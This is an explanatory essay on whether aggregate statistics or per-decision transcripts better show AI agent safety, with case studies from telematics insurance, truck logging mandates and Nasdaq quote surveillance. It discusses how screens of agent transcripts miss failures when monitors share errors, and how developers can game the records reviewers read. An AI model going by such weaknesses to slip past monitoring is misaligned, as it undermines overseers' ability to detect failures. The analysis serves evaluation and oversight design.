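# Aggregate Statistics or Per-Decision Records: How the Granularity of Safety Evidence Affects the Deployment of AI Agents

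## Two kinds of safety evidence and the arithmetic of rare failures

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or driving a car. People who judge whether an agent is safe, such as regulators, insurers, customers and the developer's own staff, can use two kinds of evidence. An aggregate statistic is a count, rate or score that summarises many decisions without showing any individual one. Examples include crashes per million miles and the percentage of test tasks that an agent finished without doing damage. A per-decision record is a stored account of what the decision-maker saw, what it did and what followed in a single decision or run. For an AI agent, this is usually a transcript of its instructions, written reasoning, actions and their results.

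Evidence of either kind has no effect until somebody acts on it. An accountability regime is the set of rules on who keeps records, who reads them and what consequences follow. The same transcripts might go unread on a developer's server under one regime and lead to the developer losing its licence under another.

### From a whole fleet down to one action

Granularity means how finely the evidence is divided. The coarsest figures cover a whole fleet, meaning every agent in service. Progressively finer figures cover one firm, one model version, and one type of task. The finest evidence is a separate record for each action. Much published evidence falls between these extremes, such as a failure rate for one model version on one type of task.

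Anyone who holds the records can move up this scale by adding them up, but no one can recover the records from the totals. Suppose that a fleet completes 100 million tasks in a year with 100 catastrophic failures, or one per million. Every version in the fleet might fail at that rate. But the total would be the same if one version completed 90 million tasks with 10 failures and another completed 10 million with 90, which would give the second version a failure rate 81 times as high as the first. We cannot tell from the total which of these happened. Even the split by version could mislead, since the second version may have had harder tasks. Risk adjustment corrects a rate for how hard the cases were, so that those who take hard cases are not penalised, but it requires facts about the individual tasks, which the totals do not include.

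*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a published case of this loss. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, one of its early models, described a test with 328 harmful prompts, and in four cases the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. A deployment decision needs the share of responses that were harmful, because responses are what users receive, but outsiders cannot calculate that share from the published figures. Kaur also points to a general theorem behind such cases, the data processing inequality, which implies that relabelling, reformatting or aggregating results can never add evidence that was not already there.

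Records can be added up into a rate only if there is a denominator, such as the total number of miles, patients or runs, and a file of incident reports has none. The coverage of the evidence, meaning the share of all decisions that were recorded and opened to review, also matters. If a developer keeps a random tenth of its transcripts, about ten of the 100 failures above should be among them, but nobody can say how many to expect if it keeps only the transcripts that users complained about.

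### What a clean test supports

A hypothetical AI agent manages companies' databases and, in one task out of a million on average, fails catastrophically by permanently losing a customer's data. Its developer does not know this rate and runs 10,000 tests to find out. The chance that at least one test ends in catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. The developer therefore has about a 99% chance of seeing no catastrophic failures.

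Medical statisticians worked out long ago that after n independent runs with no failures, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs with no failures is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and the right-hand side is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

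The statistician Hanley popularised the rule in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to keyhole surgery, a fast-growing field in which many surgeons were reporting series of operations without a serious complication. They took well-known published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel, and calculated how high the true risk could still be. Depending on the series, it might have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations, or 12 in 100. Testers of AI agents now use the same rule to plan their tests. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a proposed benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, uses it to set the number of runs. Supporting a claim that an agent does damage less than 1% of the time takes a few hundred runs without damage in each test condition.

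For an agent that fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, 10,000 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate. Over 100 million deployed tasks, a failure rate at that bound would lead to 30,000 lost databases, compared with about 100 at the true rate. A developer can therefore truthfully report "no failures in 10,000 tests" even though those tests cannot rule out 30,000 lost databases.

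More testing lowers the bound only slowly. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million runs without a failure, and an agent with exactly that failure rate would achieve this only about 5% of the time. Testing driverless cars presents the same problem, with miles in place of runs. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a version for chatbots. If one prompt in 100 million leads a model to comply with a request that it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion uses will contain about a hundred.

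A test run with no failures also does little to distinguish safer agents from more dangerous ones when failures are this rare. An agent that fails ten times as often as the hypothetical one would still pass all 10,000 tests 90% of the time, and one that fails a hundred times as often would pass them all 37% of the time.

Statistics are still useful, and Kaur explains well where they work. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model fails at some rate or at half that rate, and runs 520 test prompts. If the rate is 1 in 100, a clean result, with no failures, is strong evidence for the lower figure, 1.4 times as strong as the evidence from a single observed failure. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, a single failure is about 266 times as strong as evidence as a clean result. The two results are equally strong evidence when the rate is roughly 0.7 divided by the number of tests. For 10,000 tests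 that is about 7 in 100,000, and the invented agent fails about 70 times less often. A count is therefore the right tool for a developer worried about failures that happen once in a hundred tasks, but before deployment it is close to worthless for failures that happen once in a million.

After deployment, counting failures becomes informative again. A hundred failures in 100 million tasks would narrow the estimated rate to between about 0.8 and 1.2 per million, but a hundred catastrophes would have to happen first.

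All these figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Test writers usually produce many variants of a few templates, and an agent that handles one variant well will tend to handle the others well too. If 10,000 tests come in families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, the standard correction that Kaur applies reduces them to the equivalent of about 2,900 independent tests, and the bound loosens from 0.03% to roughly 0.1%. A mismatch between the tests and real use is a worse problem because no formula corrects for it. A clean result on one mix of tasks puts no limit on the failure rate in another mix unless someone can argue that the two are alike.

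The bound also depends on what the tester counts as one trial. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports a test with no false alarms. That result puts the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 13.9% when the trials are 20 physical components, but at 5.4% when they are 54 finer units. The lower figure holds only if the 54 units behave independently, and the protocol bases its official verdict on the 20 components.

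*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a more drastic example. Developers sometimes test whether an agent could complete a dangerous project by dividing the project into milestones and starting the agent at each one, hoping that it fails. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, those forty failures support the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the whole project within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support that claim for only 10 attempts. The count of failures does not record whether the agent keeps its progress.

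The rule of three can also be misused in the other direction, by treating the worst case that the data cannot exclude as a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new dye for X-ray imaging that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule puts the upper bound at 1.8%. But the dye it replaced caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and an analyst who starts from that figure, with a good deal of uncertainty around it, estimates a risk of 0.022% for the next patient. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an overview of drug-safety methods, notes that official guidance uses the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that never appeared in trials, which can make some of them look more common than they are. Starting from background knowledge is the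 better method where that knowledge exists. The new dye had a predecessor with a long track record, but a new kind of AI agent may not, and the estimate would then depend mostly on the choice of starting point.

### Searching the records

Now suppose the developer stores a transcript of each of the 100 million tasks. The archive contains all 100 failures, but nobody can read that many transcripts, so the developer runs an automatic screen that flags transcripts for closer review. Suppose the screen performs well, catching 90% of failures and wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless tasks. It flags 90 of the 100 failures, along with about 100,000 harmless transcripts. A reviewer who opens a flagged transcript has roughly one chance in 1,100 of finding a real failure.

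A second screen of equal quality, applied only to the flagged records, keeps 90% of the 90 true flags, or 81, and 0.1% of the 100,000 false ones, or 100. One careful reader could review the remaining 181 transcripts in a few days. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI systems that test computer defences by attacking them, gives the general formula, in which each screen multiplies the odds that a flagged record is a real failure by the screen's catch rate divided by its false-flag rate, here 0.9/0.001 = 900. The odds start at one to a million, and two screens multiply them by 900 × 900 = 810,000. The result is 0.81 to 1, or 81 true flags for every 100 false ones.

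The multiplication is valid only if the two screens make their mistakes independently. According to *Agentic Security*, developers routinely break this condition by using one AI model with different instructions for each screen, or two models from the same family. Such screens tend to make mistakes on the same inputs, and in the extreme case the second adds only delay. Even if the second screen repeats the first one's mistake on only one in ten of the false flags, about 10,000 of them remain.

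| Screening of 100 million records | True flags | False flags | Flagged records per real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 90 | about 100,000 | about 1,100 |
| Two independent screens | 81 | about 100 | about 2 |
| Two screens that share a tenth of their false flags | about 81 | about 10,000 | about 125 |
| Two screens with identical errors | 90 | about 100,000 | about 1,100 |

The table leaves out the failures that were never flagged. The first screen missed ten, and the second was never run on them. Running both screens over the whole archive would catch 99 of the 100 failures, again assuming that their misses are independent, but it would also raise some 200,000 false flags. If every screen misses the same kinds of failure, the ten stay hidden however many screens the developer adds. The developer might not know this, because the 90% catch rate was measured on failures that somebody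 had already found, a sample that excludes any kind of failure no one has recognised.

Uncertainty about a screen's error rates can also lead a reviewer to misjudge a single flag. Winkler and colleagues studied this problem after Smith's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, following about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects around one baby in 250,000. Her chance of having it was 1.8% using the "cautious" upper bound from the rule of three as the false-positive rate, and 5.3% using their best estimate of that rate. The cautious bound therefore understated her risk. Similarly, a reviewer who assumes the worst about a screen's false-positive rate will dismiss flags that deserve attention.

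Both kinds of evidence can miss a failure that nobody has defined. A screen for deleted data won't catch an agent that copies the data to the wrong customer. Test counts have the same weakness, since Kaur's harm rates all depend on a scoring rule that defines which events count as harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for researchers who combine medical studies, recommends checking, for any report of zero harms, how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. Once someone has described the new failure, a developer with an archive can search it again, back to the first day of deployment, while a developer who kept only the totals has to start counting from that point on.

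Records can also reveal a risk when testing produces no catastrophe, because they show precursors. A precursor is a minor event, such as a near miss, that shares causes with a catastrophe and happens more often. Suppose the database agent aims a delete command at the wrong database once in every thousand tasks, and a permission check stops all but one in a thousand of those commands. The catastrophe rate is still one in a million. But 10,000 test runs will contain about ten blocked commands and probably no catastrophes, so anyone who reads the transcripts will see the problem before a customer loses anything.

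Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a forecasting method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that has never produced a harmful answer still has some probability of producing one. The team measured that probability for each test question, fitted a line to the ten riskiest questions to show how quickly risk rises as questions get rarer, and extended the line to the number of questions expected in deployment. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. This improves on pass-or-fail counting because the method can forecast risk without observing any failures.

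The method fails, though, when the worst risk comes from a rare type of input that the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum tried it on real user messages marked as toxic, forecasting how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Finer evidence helps predict risk somewhat beyond the test set, but it won't predict failures that have a different cause from those in the test set.

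### How evidence changes what people do

Developers know what evidence others will see, and they behave accordingly. Economists study this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose effort it cannot observe. Here, the economists' agent is the developer, not the AI system. The developer's effort is the care it takes over safety, and the principal is whoever holds it to account.

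Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when a principal who already sees the outcome should also use another signal. Under his informativeness principle, a signal is worth using if and only if it carries information about effort that the outcome does not. Let x be the outcome, y the signal and a the effort. The signal is worthless exactly when the joint probability of x and y can be written as g(x, y) × h(x, a), so that effort appears only in the factor without y. In that case, x is a sufficient statistic for a.

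One of Holmström's examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. Some breakdowns come from parts he maintains and others from a part beyond his control. If nobody can tell which part failed, he loses pay for bad luck. If the owner can find out, a better contract can pay him more when the faulty part was not his responsibility. An insurance example shows a signal without value. If a homeowner's precautions affect the chance of a burglary but not the amount stolen, the insurer learns nothing about the precautions from the amount. The insurer should therefore charge a fixed deductible for any burglary and cover the rest.

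The principle is a strong argument for records when catastrophes are rare. Suppose a careful developer produces the agent that causes one catastrophe per million tasks, and a careless developer produces one that is ten times as dangerous. After 10,000 tasks, most likely neither agent has caused a catastrophe, so outcomes barely distinguish them. If the careless developer's agent also aims delete commands at the wrong database ten times as often, the transcripts will show about 100 blocked commands for that agent and 10 for the other, which is a large enough difference to tell them apart.

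The signal can be noisy and still have value, and the principal need not collect it every time. Holmström discusses checking only after bad outcomes and checking at random. Random checks work especially well if the record shows exactly what the party did and the penalty can be large, because even a very small chance of inspection is then enough to deter misconduct.

The principle assumes that a signal costs nothing to gather and use, but reading transcripts costs money, and the principle does not measure how much the signal is worth. Holmström's proof also relied on a mathematical shortcut whose general validity he left unsettled, although *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* reports that economists regard the principle as perhaps the most robust result in the field. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb found that the gain from a more precise signal can shrink towards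 zero when the incentive problem is mild. Sometimes the total is also enough. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described a model of a salesperson who chooses each day how hard to work. The best contract in this model pays a fixed rate on total sales and ignores when each sale took place, so a daily log would not improve it.

The other result, known as the multitask result, explains how evidence can make conduct worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered jobs in which only some parts of the work can be measured well. Because attention to one part takes attention from another, rewarding the measured part draws effort away from the unmeasured part. Their leading example was the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would crowd out curiosity, creative thinking and the ability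 to write and speak well. Similarly, paying factory workers by the piece increases output but may lead to poor quality and badly maintained machines. The harder the neglected work is to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured work should be, and in the extreme case a fixed wage is best.

Gaming is dishonest in a way that shifting effort towards the measured task is not. It improves the evidence without improving safety or whatever else the evidence was supposed to track. Holmström's lecture gives the example of Wells Fargo, an American bank that measured its branch managers every day on sales of extra products. As the bank tightened its targets, some managers opened accounts that customers had never asked for. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and lost far more through damage to its reputation.

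The multitask result does not favor records over statistics, because a record is also a measurement. A developer who knows that reviewers read transcripts can put its effort into transcripts that read well. Coverage matters because a developer saving effort would naturally take less care with whatever goes unrecorded. The informativeness principle gives a reason to look at more, but the multitask result implies that each thing looked at will change, sometimes for the worse. Theory does not settle which effect is larger, since that depends on the trade, the penalty and the people involved. The costs and penalties that would decide the developer's choice for the invented agent come later.

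Insurers, market regulators, hospitals and driverless-taxi operators have made versions of this comparison for years, some for decades, and AI developers have now started. Three questions apply to each case: what did the evidence detect, what did people game, and how did they change their behavior because someone was counting outcomes or reading records?

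## Telematics car insurance and truckers' electronic logs

Car insurers have to estimate how dangerous a driver is from very few crashes. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) analyses American data in which the average driver made 0.05 liability claims every six months, or about one every ten years. (Liability insurance pays for the harm a driver does to other people.) A driver with this average risk has about a 95% chance of getting through six months without a claim, and a driver twice as dangerous has about a 90% chance, so a claim-free six months hardly helps the insurer tell them apart.

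An insurer without driving data therefore sets prices by group. It multiplies a base rate for the state by factors for the driver's age, the car, the neighbourhood, past accidents and traffic offences, credit history and the amount of cover, then adds something for overheads and profit. Most of these factors are aggregate statistics about other people. The driver's own crashes count once they happen. A recent claim added 10% to 50% to the renewal price at the insurer in the study. But two 20-year-olds with the same car, address and clean record pay the same, even if one of them regularly tailgates.

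Telematics insurance can distinguish between these two drivers. A plug-in device or phone app records when, how far and how fast somebody drives, and how hard they brake. The insurer uses a formula to turn this data into a score, which determines a discount. *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey showing that nearly one in five US drivers belonged to such a scheme by 2023.

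### From thousands of trips to one number

The insurer collects a detailed driving record but aggregates it before it has any consequence for the driver. The insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied told customers that it tracked mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, but not how it weighted them. It reduced about five months of driving to a single number, and the average monitored driver got an extra 7% off at renewal. If a driver crashed during those months, the insurer's rules did not let the monitoring data affect the claim or later premiums for the crash, even if it had recorded the seconds before the collision.

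Another large US insurer worked in a similar way. *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) analyzes the insurer's data on each customer's daily score, hard braking and mileage. The insurer kept the scoring formula secret, but braking and mileage explained about 60% of the variation in the score. After up to 26 weeks, the insurer used the daily scores to set a permanent discount of at most 25%, and 12% on average.

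A telematics score is still an aggregate statistic, but it is much more informative because it summarises one driver's own decisions instead of the claims of similar people. Jin and Vasserman sorted monitored drivers into five groups by score and looked at their claims in the six months after monitoring ended. The groups ranged from 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers to 40% more. A driver whose score was one standard deviation worse than average made 29% more claims, and controlling for past claims barely changed that estimate.

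The score can do this because it counts precursors to crashes, such as hard braking. Ebert and colleagues cite research in which unsafe drivers braked hard more than four times as often as safe ones. The customers in Soleymanian's study braked hard several times a day, so an insurer can record hundreds of these events from a driver who may not make a claim for ten years.

### What monitoring did to crash risk

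Monitored drivers might make fewer claims because careful people volunteer, or because people take more care when an insurer is watching. Jin and Vasserman separated these explanations using one insurer's records of more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, the period in which it introduced monitoring. The insurer offered monitoring only to new customers, gave those who joined an average discount of 4.6%, and stopped monitoring them after their first six-month policy, apart from a few who finished late.

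The study compared each monitored driver's claims during that first policy with the same driver's claims afterwards. It then subtracted the change over the same period among drivers who never joined, a method known as difference-in-differences. Claims were 23% lower while the device was in use than after it was removed. The device was in the car for only 142 days on average, so Jin and Vasserman scaled the figure up to a full six months, which gave a reduction of about 30%. They found no sign that the two groups' claims diverged in later periods, when neither group was monitored.

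Much of the improvement was temporary. Drivers' extra care while monitored accounted for 64% of the gap in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers in the first six months, and it ended when the device was removed. The rest of the gap arose because safer drivers were more likely to join. In the following six months, those who had joined still made 22% fewer claims than people who had declined.

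Driving well only while the insurer is recording doesn't quite fit the definition of gaming, because the drivers really did avoid crashes in those months. But it makes the score overstate how safely they will drive later. An insurer can correct for this by basing the discount for each score on the later claims of drivers who received that score. This requires many drivers and a later period in which to count their claims, and someone judging a single new product may have neither.

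The 30% figure applies to people who volunteered and finished the programme. Drivers who refused may have been less able to change, so a compulsory scheme might achieve less. The study also could not separate the effect of the money from the effect of knowing somebody was watching.

### Why few drivers joined

Despite the discounts, only 10% to 20% of the insurer's eligible customers completed monitoring. Jin and Vasserman estimated from drivers' choices that the average person would need to expect a gain of $93, about 12% of a year's premium, before agreeing to monitoring. This sum covers everything people disliked about the scheme, and the data do not separate loss of privacy, effort and misunderstanding. Riskier drivers disliked monitoring more. Inertia also kept numbers down. The average driver was giving up $284 a year by not moving to a cheaper insurer, so a good offer from the monitoring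 company attracted few of its rivals' customers.

Of the drivers who started, 27% did not finish. Almost all of them left during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect and let them leave without penalty. Crashes did not prompt them to leave, since only 13 of more than 10,000 claims by monitored drivers came within a week of someone dropping out. In Soleymanian's data, about 15% of participants removed the device in weeks 11 and 12, just after the insurer had updated their discount. They could still keep a discount based on their driving so far. Both schemes let drivers see the evidence about their driving before deciding whether to provide more. An insurer that averaged only the finishers' results would overestimate how safely the whole starting group drove.

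Many careful drivers refused monitoring because they disliked it, and drivers facing a surcharge could switch to a competitor. This prevented what economists call unraveling, in which the safest drivers join, the insurer infers that the rest are riskier and charges them more, the safest of those then join, and so on until only the worst drivers are unmonitored. In Jin and Vasserman's simulation, the most profitable surcharge for unmonitored drivers was only 2.7%, while the most profitable discount for joining was 22.1%. A person's refusal to produce evidence reveals little about their safety when producing it is unpleasant and they can easily go elsewhere.

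### Who may use the data

The insurer kept its monitoring data to itself. Regulators might prefer to make it share the data, so that a safe driver could take a good score to any company. Jin and Vasserman simulated such a rule and found that fewer drivers would be monitored under it than if the insurer could keep the data and set its prices freely.

The reason is that the insurer pays people to join the monitoring program and recovers the money at renewal, when it alone knows which customers are safer than expected. A driver who turns out to be 30% safer might stay for a discount well below 30%, because no competitor knows enough to offer more. Under compulsory sharing, competitors would see the score and bid for that driver without having paid for any monitoring. The insurer would then gain less from the data and offer smaller discounts for joining.

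| Jin and Vasserman's estimates | Pricing as observed | Insurer's most profitable pricing | Compulsory data sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for joining | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Share of the market monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Yearly gain per driver, compared with observed pricing | – | $4.70 | $2.20 |

In the simulation, sharing reduces monitoring from 4.4% to 3.4% of the market, but 3.4% is still higher than the 3.0% in the actual data, because regulators and the company's own managers had kept its prices away from the most profitable level. The simulation also assumed that no competitor would start its own monitoring. This was realistic for the three states it covered, where the insurer had no such rival until late 2016, but a year later insurers with over 60% of the US market offered some form of monitoring. Jin and Vasserman suggest a compromise modelled on patents, in which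 the insurer keeps the data for a short time and then has to share it. Insuring AI agents will raise the same problem of who pays for the records and who profits from them.

### Which habits changed

Soleymanian and colleagues compared each customer's later weeks with the first week and found that hard braking fell by 21% over six months, but mileage did not change. They think this is because braking gently takes little effort and the device beeps after every hard brake, whereas driving less might mean giving up a job or a school run. Drivers under 35 improved the most. Customers also improved more in states with higher premiums, where a percentage discount is worth more, so the discount seems to have mattered as well as the feedback.

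That study had no data on drivers before the device was installed and no comparison group without feedback. Ebert and colleagues ran a randomised trial with a baseline period and a control group. They recorded 1,449 drivers through a phone app for six weeks and then divided them into four groups. For the next twelve weeks, one group received nothing, while the other three got weekly text messages about their driving and could earn up to $100 for driving safely. These three groups sped 11% to 13% less than the group that received nothing, braked hard 16% to 21% less and accelerated rapidly 16% to 25% less. They used handheld phones as much as before, even though the app recorded phone use and included it in their score.

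In this trial the improvements lasted for six weeks after the messages and rewards stopped, whereas Jin and Vasserman found that claims rose again. These results may not conflict, because the app kept recording during those six weeks, while Jin and Vasserman's drivers had no device in the car. The trial also measured driving habits rather than crashes. It is good evidence that people don't relapse as soon as the reward ends, but it doesn't show how they drive when no one is recording.

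Drivers in the three feedback groups improved, but they earned an average of only $2.67 more than the comparison group would have earned with its scores. Either the feedback caused most of the improvement or the drivers overestimated how much they would earn by driving better.

### Electronic logs for truck drivers

American truck drivers have kept logs of their hours since 1938. Under the current rules, most may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour window, which keeps running while they wait at a warehouse. For decades they kept the logs on paper and could falsify them to hide extra hours. IIHS, a road-safety institute, petitioned for automatic recorders 29 years before the government required them (*Electronic log mandate is finally on the books*, 2016). The requirement came in a December 2015 rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (Federal Register,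 2015), and took effect on 18 December 2017.

An electronic logging device connects to the engine and records when the truck moves. According to Land Line, a magazine published by an association of independent truckers, paper logs recorded time in 15-minute steps, while the devices track drivers to the second. The electronic log is much closer to a per-decision record than an insurer's score is, because a roadside inspector looks at the log itself and can penalise a driver for a single day over the limit.

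The Department of Transportation forecast that electronic logging devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Carriers that had already chosen to install them tended to have fewer crashes, but like the motorists who volunteered for monitoring, these carriers may have been safer to begin with.

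Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2019) tested the forecast in *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* and published a revised version in a journal two years later. They used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable truck crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these carriers as the control group and tested whether smaller carriers changed more.

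The devices clearly increased compliance with the hours limits. Supply Chain Dive, citing the working paper, reported that the share of inspections that found an hours violation fell from 6% before the mandate to 3.8% during a period of light enforcement, and to 2.5% once strict enforcement began in April 2018. *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019) reports the researchers' results by carrier size.

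| Size of carrier | Inspections finding an intentional hours violation | Unsafe-driving violations per week, 2017 to 2018 | Crashes per week, 2017 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-operators (independent drivers) | 10.6%, falling to 6.0% | up 43.4% | up 11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | large fall | up 18.6% | up by roughly as much |
| Large carriers | very few throughout | up 6.5% | slight fall, within the range of chance |

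Unsafe driving here means offences such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. The table makes simple year-to-year comparisons. In the published version, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations and 26% more unsafe-driving violations after the mandate. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) calls this offence displacement, a criminology term for people committing more of one offence when they can no longer get away with another.

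The evidence on crashes is weaker than the evidence on violations. Weekly truck crashes went from 1,717 before the mandate to 1,912 under light enforcement and 1,703 under strict enforcement, according to Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn't reduced crashes, study reveals*. The peak came in winter, so the weather could explain part of it. The forecast reduction was also only about 35 crashes a week, or 2% of the total, which a change in the weather or in freight volumes could easily hide. Comparing carriers by size helps because any benefit from the devices should have appeared mainly among the small carriers that had just installed them. Instead, their crashes rose relative to those of the large carriers. Growth among small carriers in 2018 might have explained this, but the conclusion held after the researchers allowed for freight volumes and newly registered carriers.

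They say only that crashes did not fall and may have risen. That caution seems right, because the data stop five months into strict enforcement. No later evidence has supported the forecast. Five years after strict enforcement began, FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reported that the government still could not confirm that the mandate had made the roads safer.

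### Falsified logs and predictable inspections

The devices did not end false logs either. Some carriers and device suppliers edit the logs to hide excess hours, and many in the industry see this as a growing problem, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. In the early years of the mandate, the regulator did little to vet devices before approving them. It has since overhauled the process but still does not require independent certification. It removed 38 devices from its approved list in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026). Overdrive's *ELD registry cleanup* reports that one supplier on a later list of removals had previously sold a device that allowed a driver to operate for 47 hours before a fatal crash. Inspectors now have instructions to look for tampering as well as excess hours, according to Tank Transport's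 *Roadcheck ELD Enforcement Tightens as CVSA and FMCSA Raise the Stakes* (2026).

Falsifying a log is gaming in the strict sense. A falsified log is also worse than no log, because a clean record gives an inspector a reason to let the truck go. The carrier chooses and pays for the device that will provide evidence against it, so a supplier can attract customers by being willing to edit logs.

Even accurate logs did not make every driver comply. Inspectors carry out millions of checks a year but rarely inspect any one driver, and Scott and his colleagues think this is why owner-operators' violations levelled off at 5% to 6% of inspections. The economist Liang found that a truck's crash rate rises by 43.5% immediately after a roadside inspection and stays higher for at least two weeks. Drivers know that another inspection is unlikely so soon, and they appear to check their trucks less and drive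 more recklessly. Liang proposes randomising the inspection schedule, which would make inspections the random checks that Holmström discussed.

### Why one record reduced crashes and the other did not

The car insurer's score covered several kinds of dangerous driving and predicted drivers' later claims. A driver who braked more gently but sped more could expect the speeding to offset what she gained from the braking. The truck log recorded only the trucker's hours, not how he drove during them. The University of Arkansas summary describes the link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes as fairly limited and the link between unsafe driving and those crashes as much stronger, so the log was a very precise record of the less important risk.

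This gap was dangerous because most of these truckers are paid by output, usually by the mile. Suppose a trucker used to drive 12 hours a day at an average of 60 miles an hour, covering 720 miles, and hid the twelfth hour in his paper log. If the device limits him to 11 hours, he covers 660 miles at that speed and loses a twelfth of his income unless he averages more than 65. Delays at warehouses add to the pressure because they use up the 14-hour window. Large carriers can avoid much of this waiting by keeping spare trailers at their customers' sites, so that a driver drops one and leaves with another, but a driver with a single truck usually has to wait. The incentive to speed is an example of the multitask result. Motorists in telematics schemes, by contrast, had no wages at stake and could get a discount for slowing down.

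The comparison is imperfect because monitoring was voluntary for the motorists and compulsory for the truckers. A compulsory score for motorists might produce more resentment and less improvement, and truckers might respond well to a score that covered speed. Recording the right behavior is also not enough to change it. Ebert and colleagues cite research finding that holding a phone multiplies the odds of a crash by between 2 and 12. Their app recorded handheld phone use, but drivers who received feedback on four habits at once did not reduce it. Earlier trials had succeeded by focusing on phone use alone and paying drivers each week for meeting modest targets.

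## Order-by-order surveillance of securities trading

American securities regulators collect a record of nearly every order to buy or sell a share, from the moment an investor gives it to a broker until it trades or is cancelled. The first such system was created in response to a scandal that two economists had uncovered using only statistics.

### The missing odd eighths

In the early 1990s, most US share prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. On Nasdaq, an electronic stock market, firms called market makers each posted a price at which they would buy a share (the bid) and a higher price at which they would sell one (the ask). The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is the inside spread. With a spread of 25 cents, an investor who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them loses $250. Popular stocks had dozens of competing market makers, so their spreads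 should have been narrow.

*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) compared 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks in 1991 with 100 stocks of similar price and market value on the New York and American exchanges. *Competition, Market Structure, and Market Imperfections* (Eisenbeiss, 2002) reports the study's figures. Over 40% of quotes on the two exchanges ended in an odd eighth (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8), compared with fewer than 16% on Nasdaq. In 70 of the 100 Nasdaq stocks, odd eighths hardly ever appeared. If nobody quotes odd eighths, the spread can't be narrower than 25 cents. Apple, one of the Nasdaq stocks, had a spread of 12.5 cents less than 2% of the time and 50 cents almost half the time. When a market maker in one of the 70 stocks did quote an odd eighth, the quote lasted less than two minutes on average, while even-eighth quotes lasted 20 to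 35 minutes.

This pattern is visible only across many quotes, because a single bid of $20 1/4 is unremarkable. If 40% of quotes normally end in odd eighths, the chance that 20 independent quotes in a row all avoid them is 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. Real quotes are not independent, but the economists had a year of them, far more than 20.

The count did not explain the pattern. Christie and Schultz tested other causes of wide spreads, such as low trading volume, and none accounted for it. They still said they had no conclusive proof of collusion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms* (1994). An executive at Nasdaq's operator accepted that spreads were rarely below 25 cents in these stocks, but called the study slanderous and said many Nasdaq stocks were volatile and thinly traded. The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of finance scholars,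 doubted that Nasdaq dealers could sustain an effective conspiracy.

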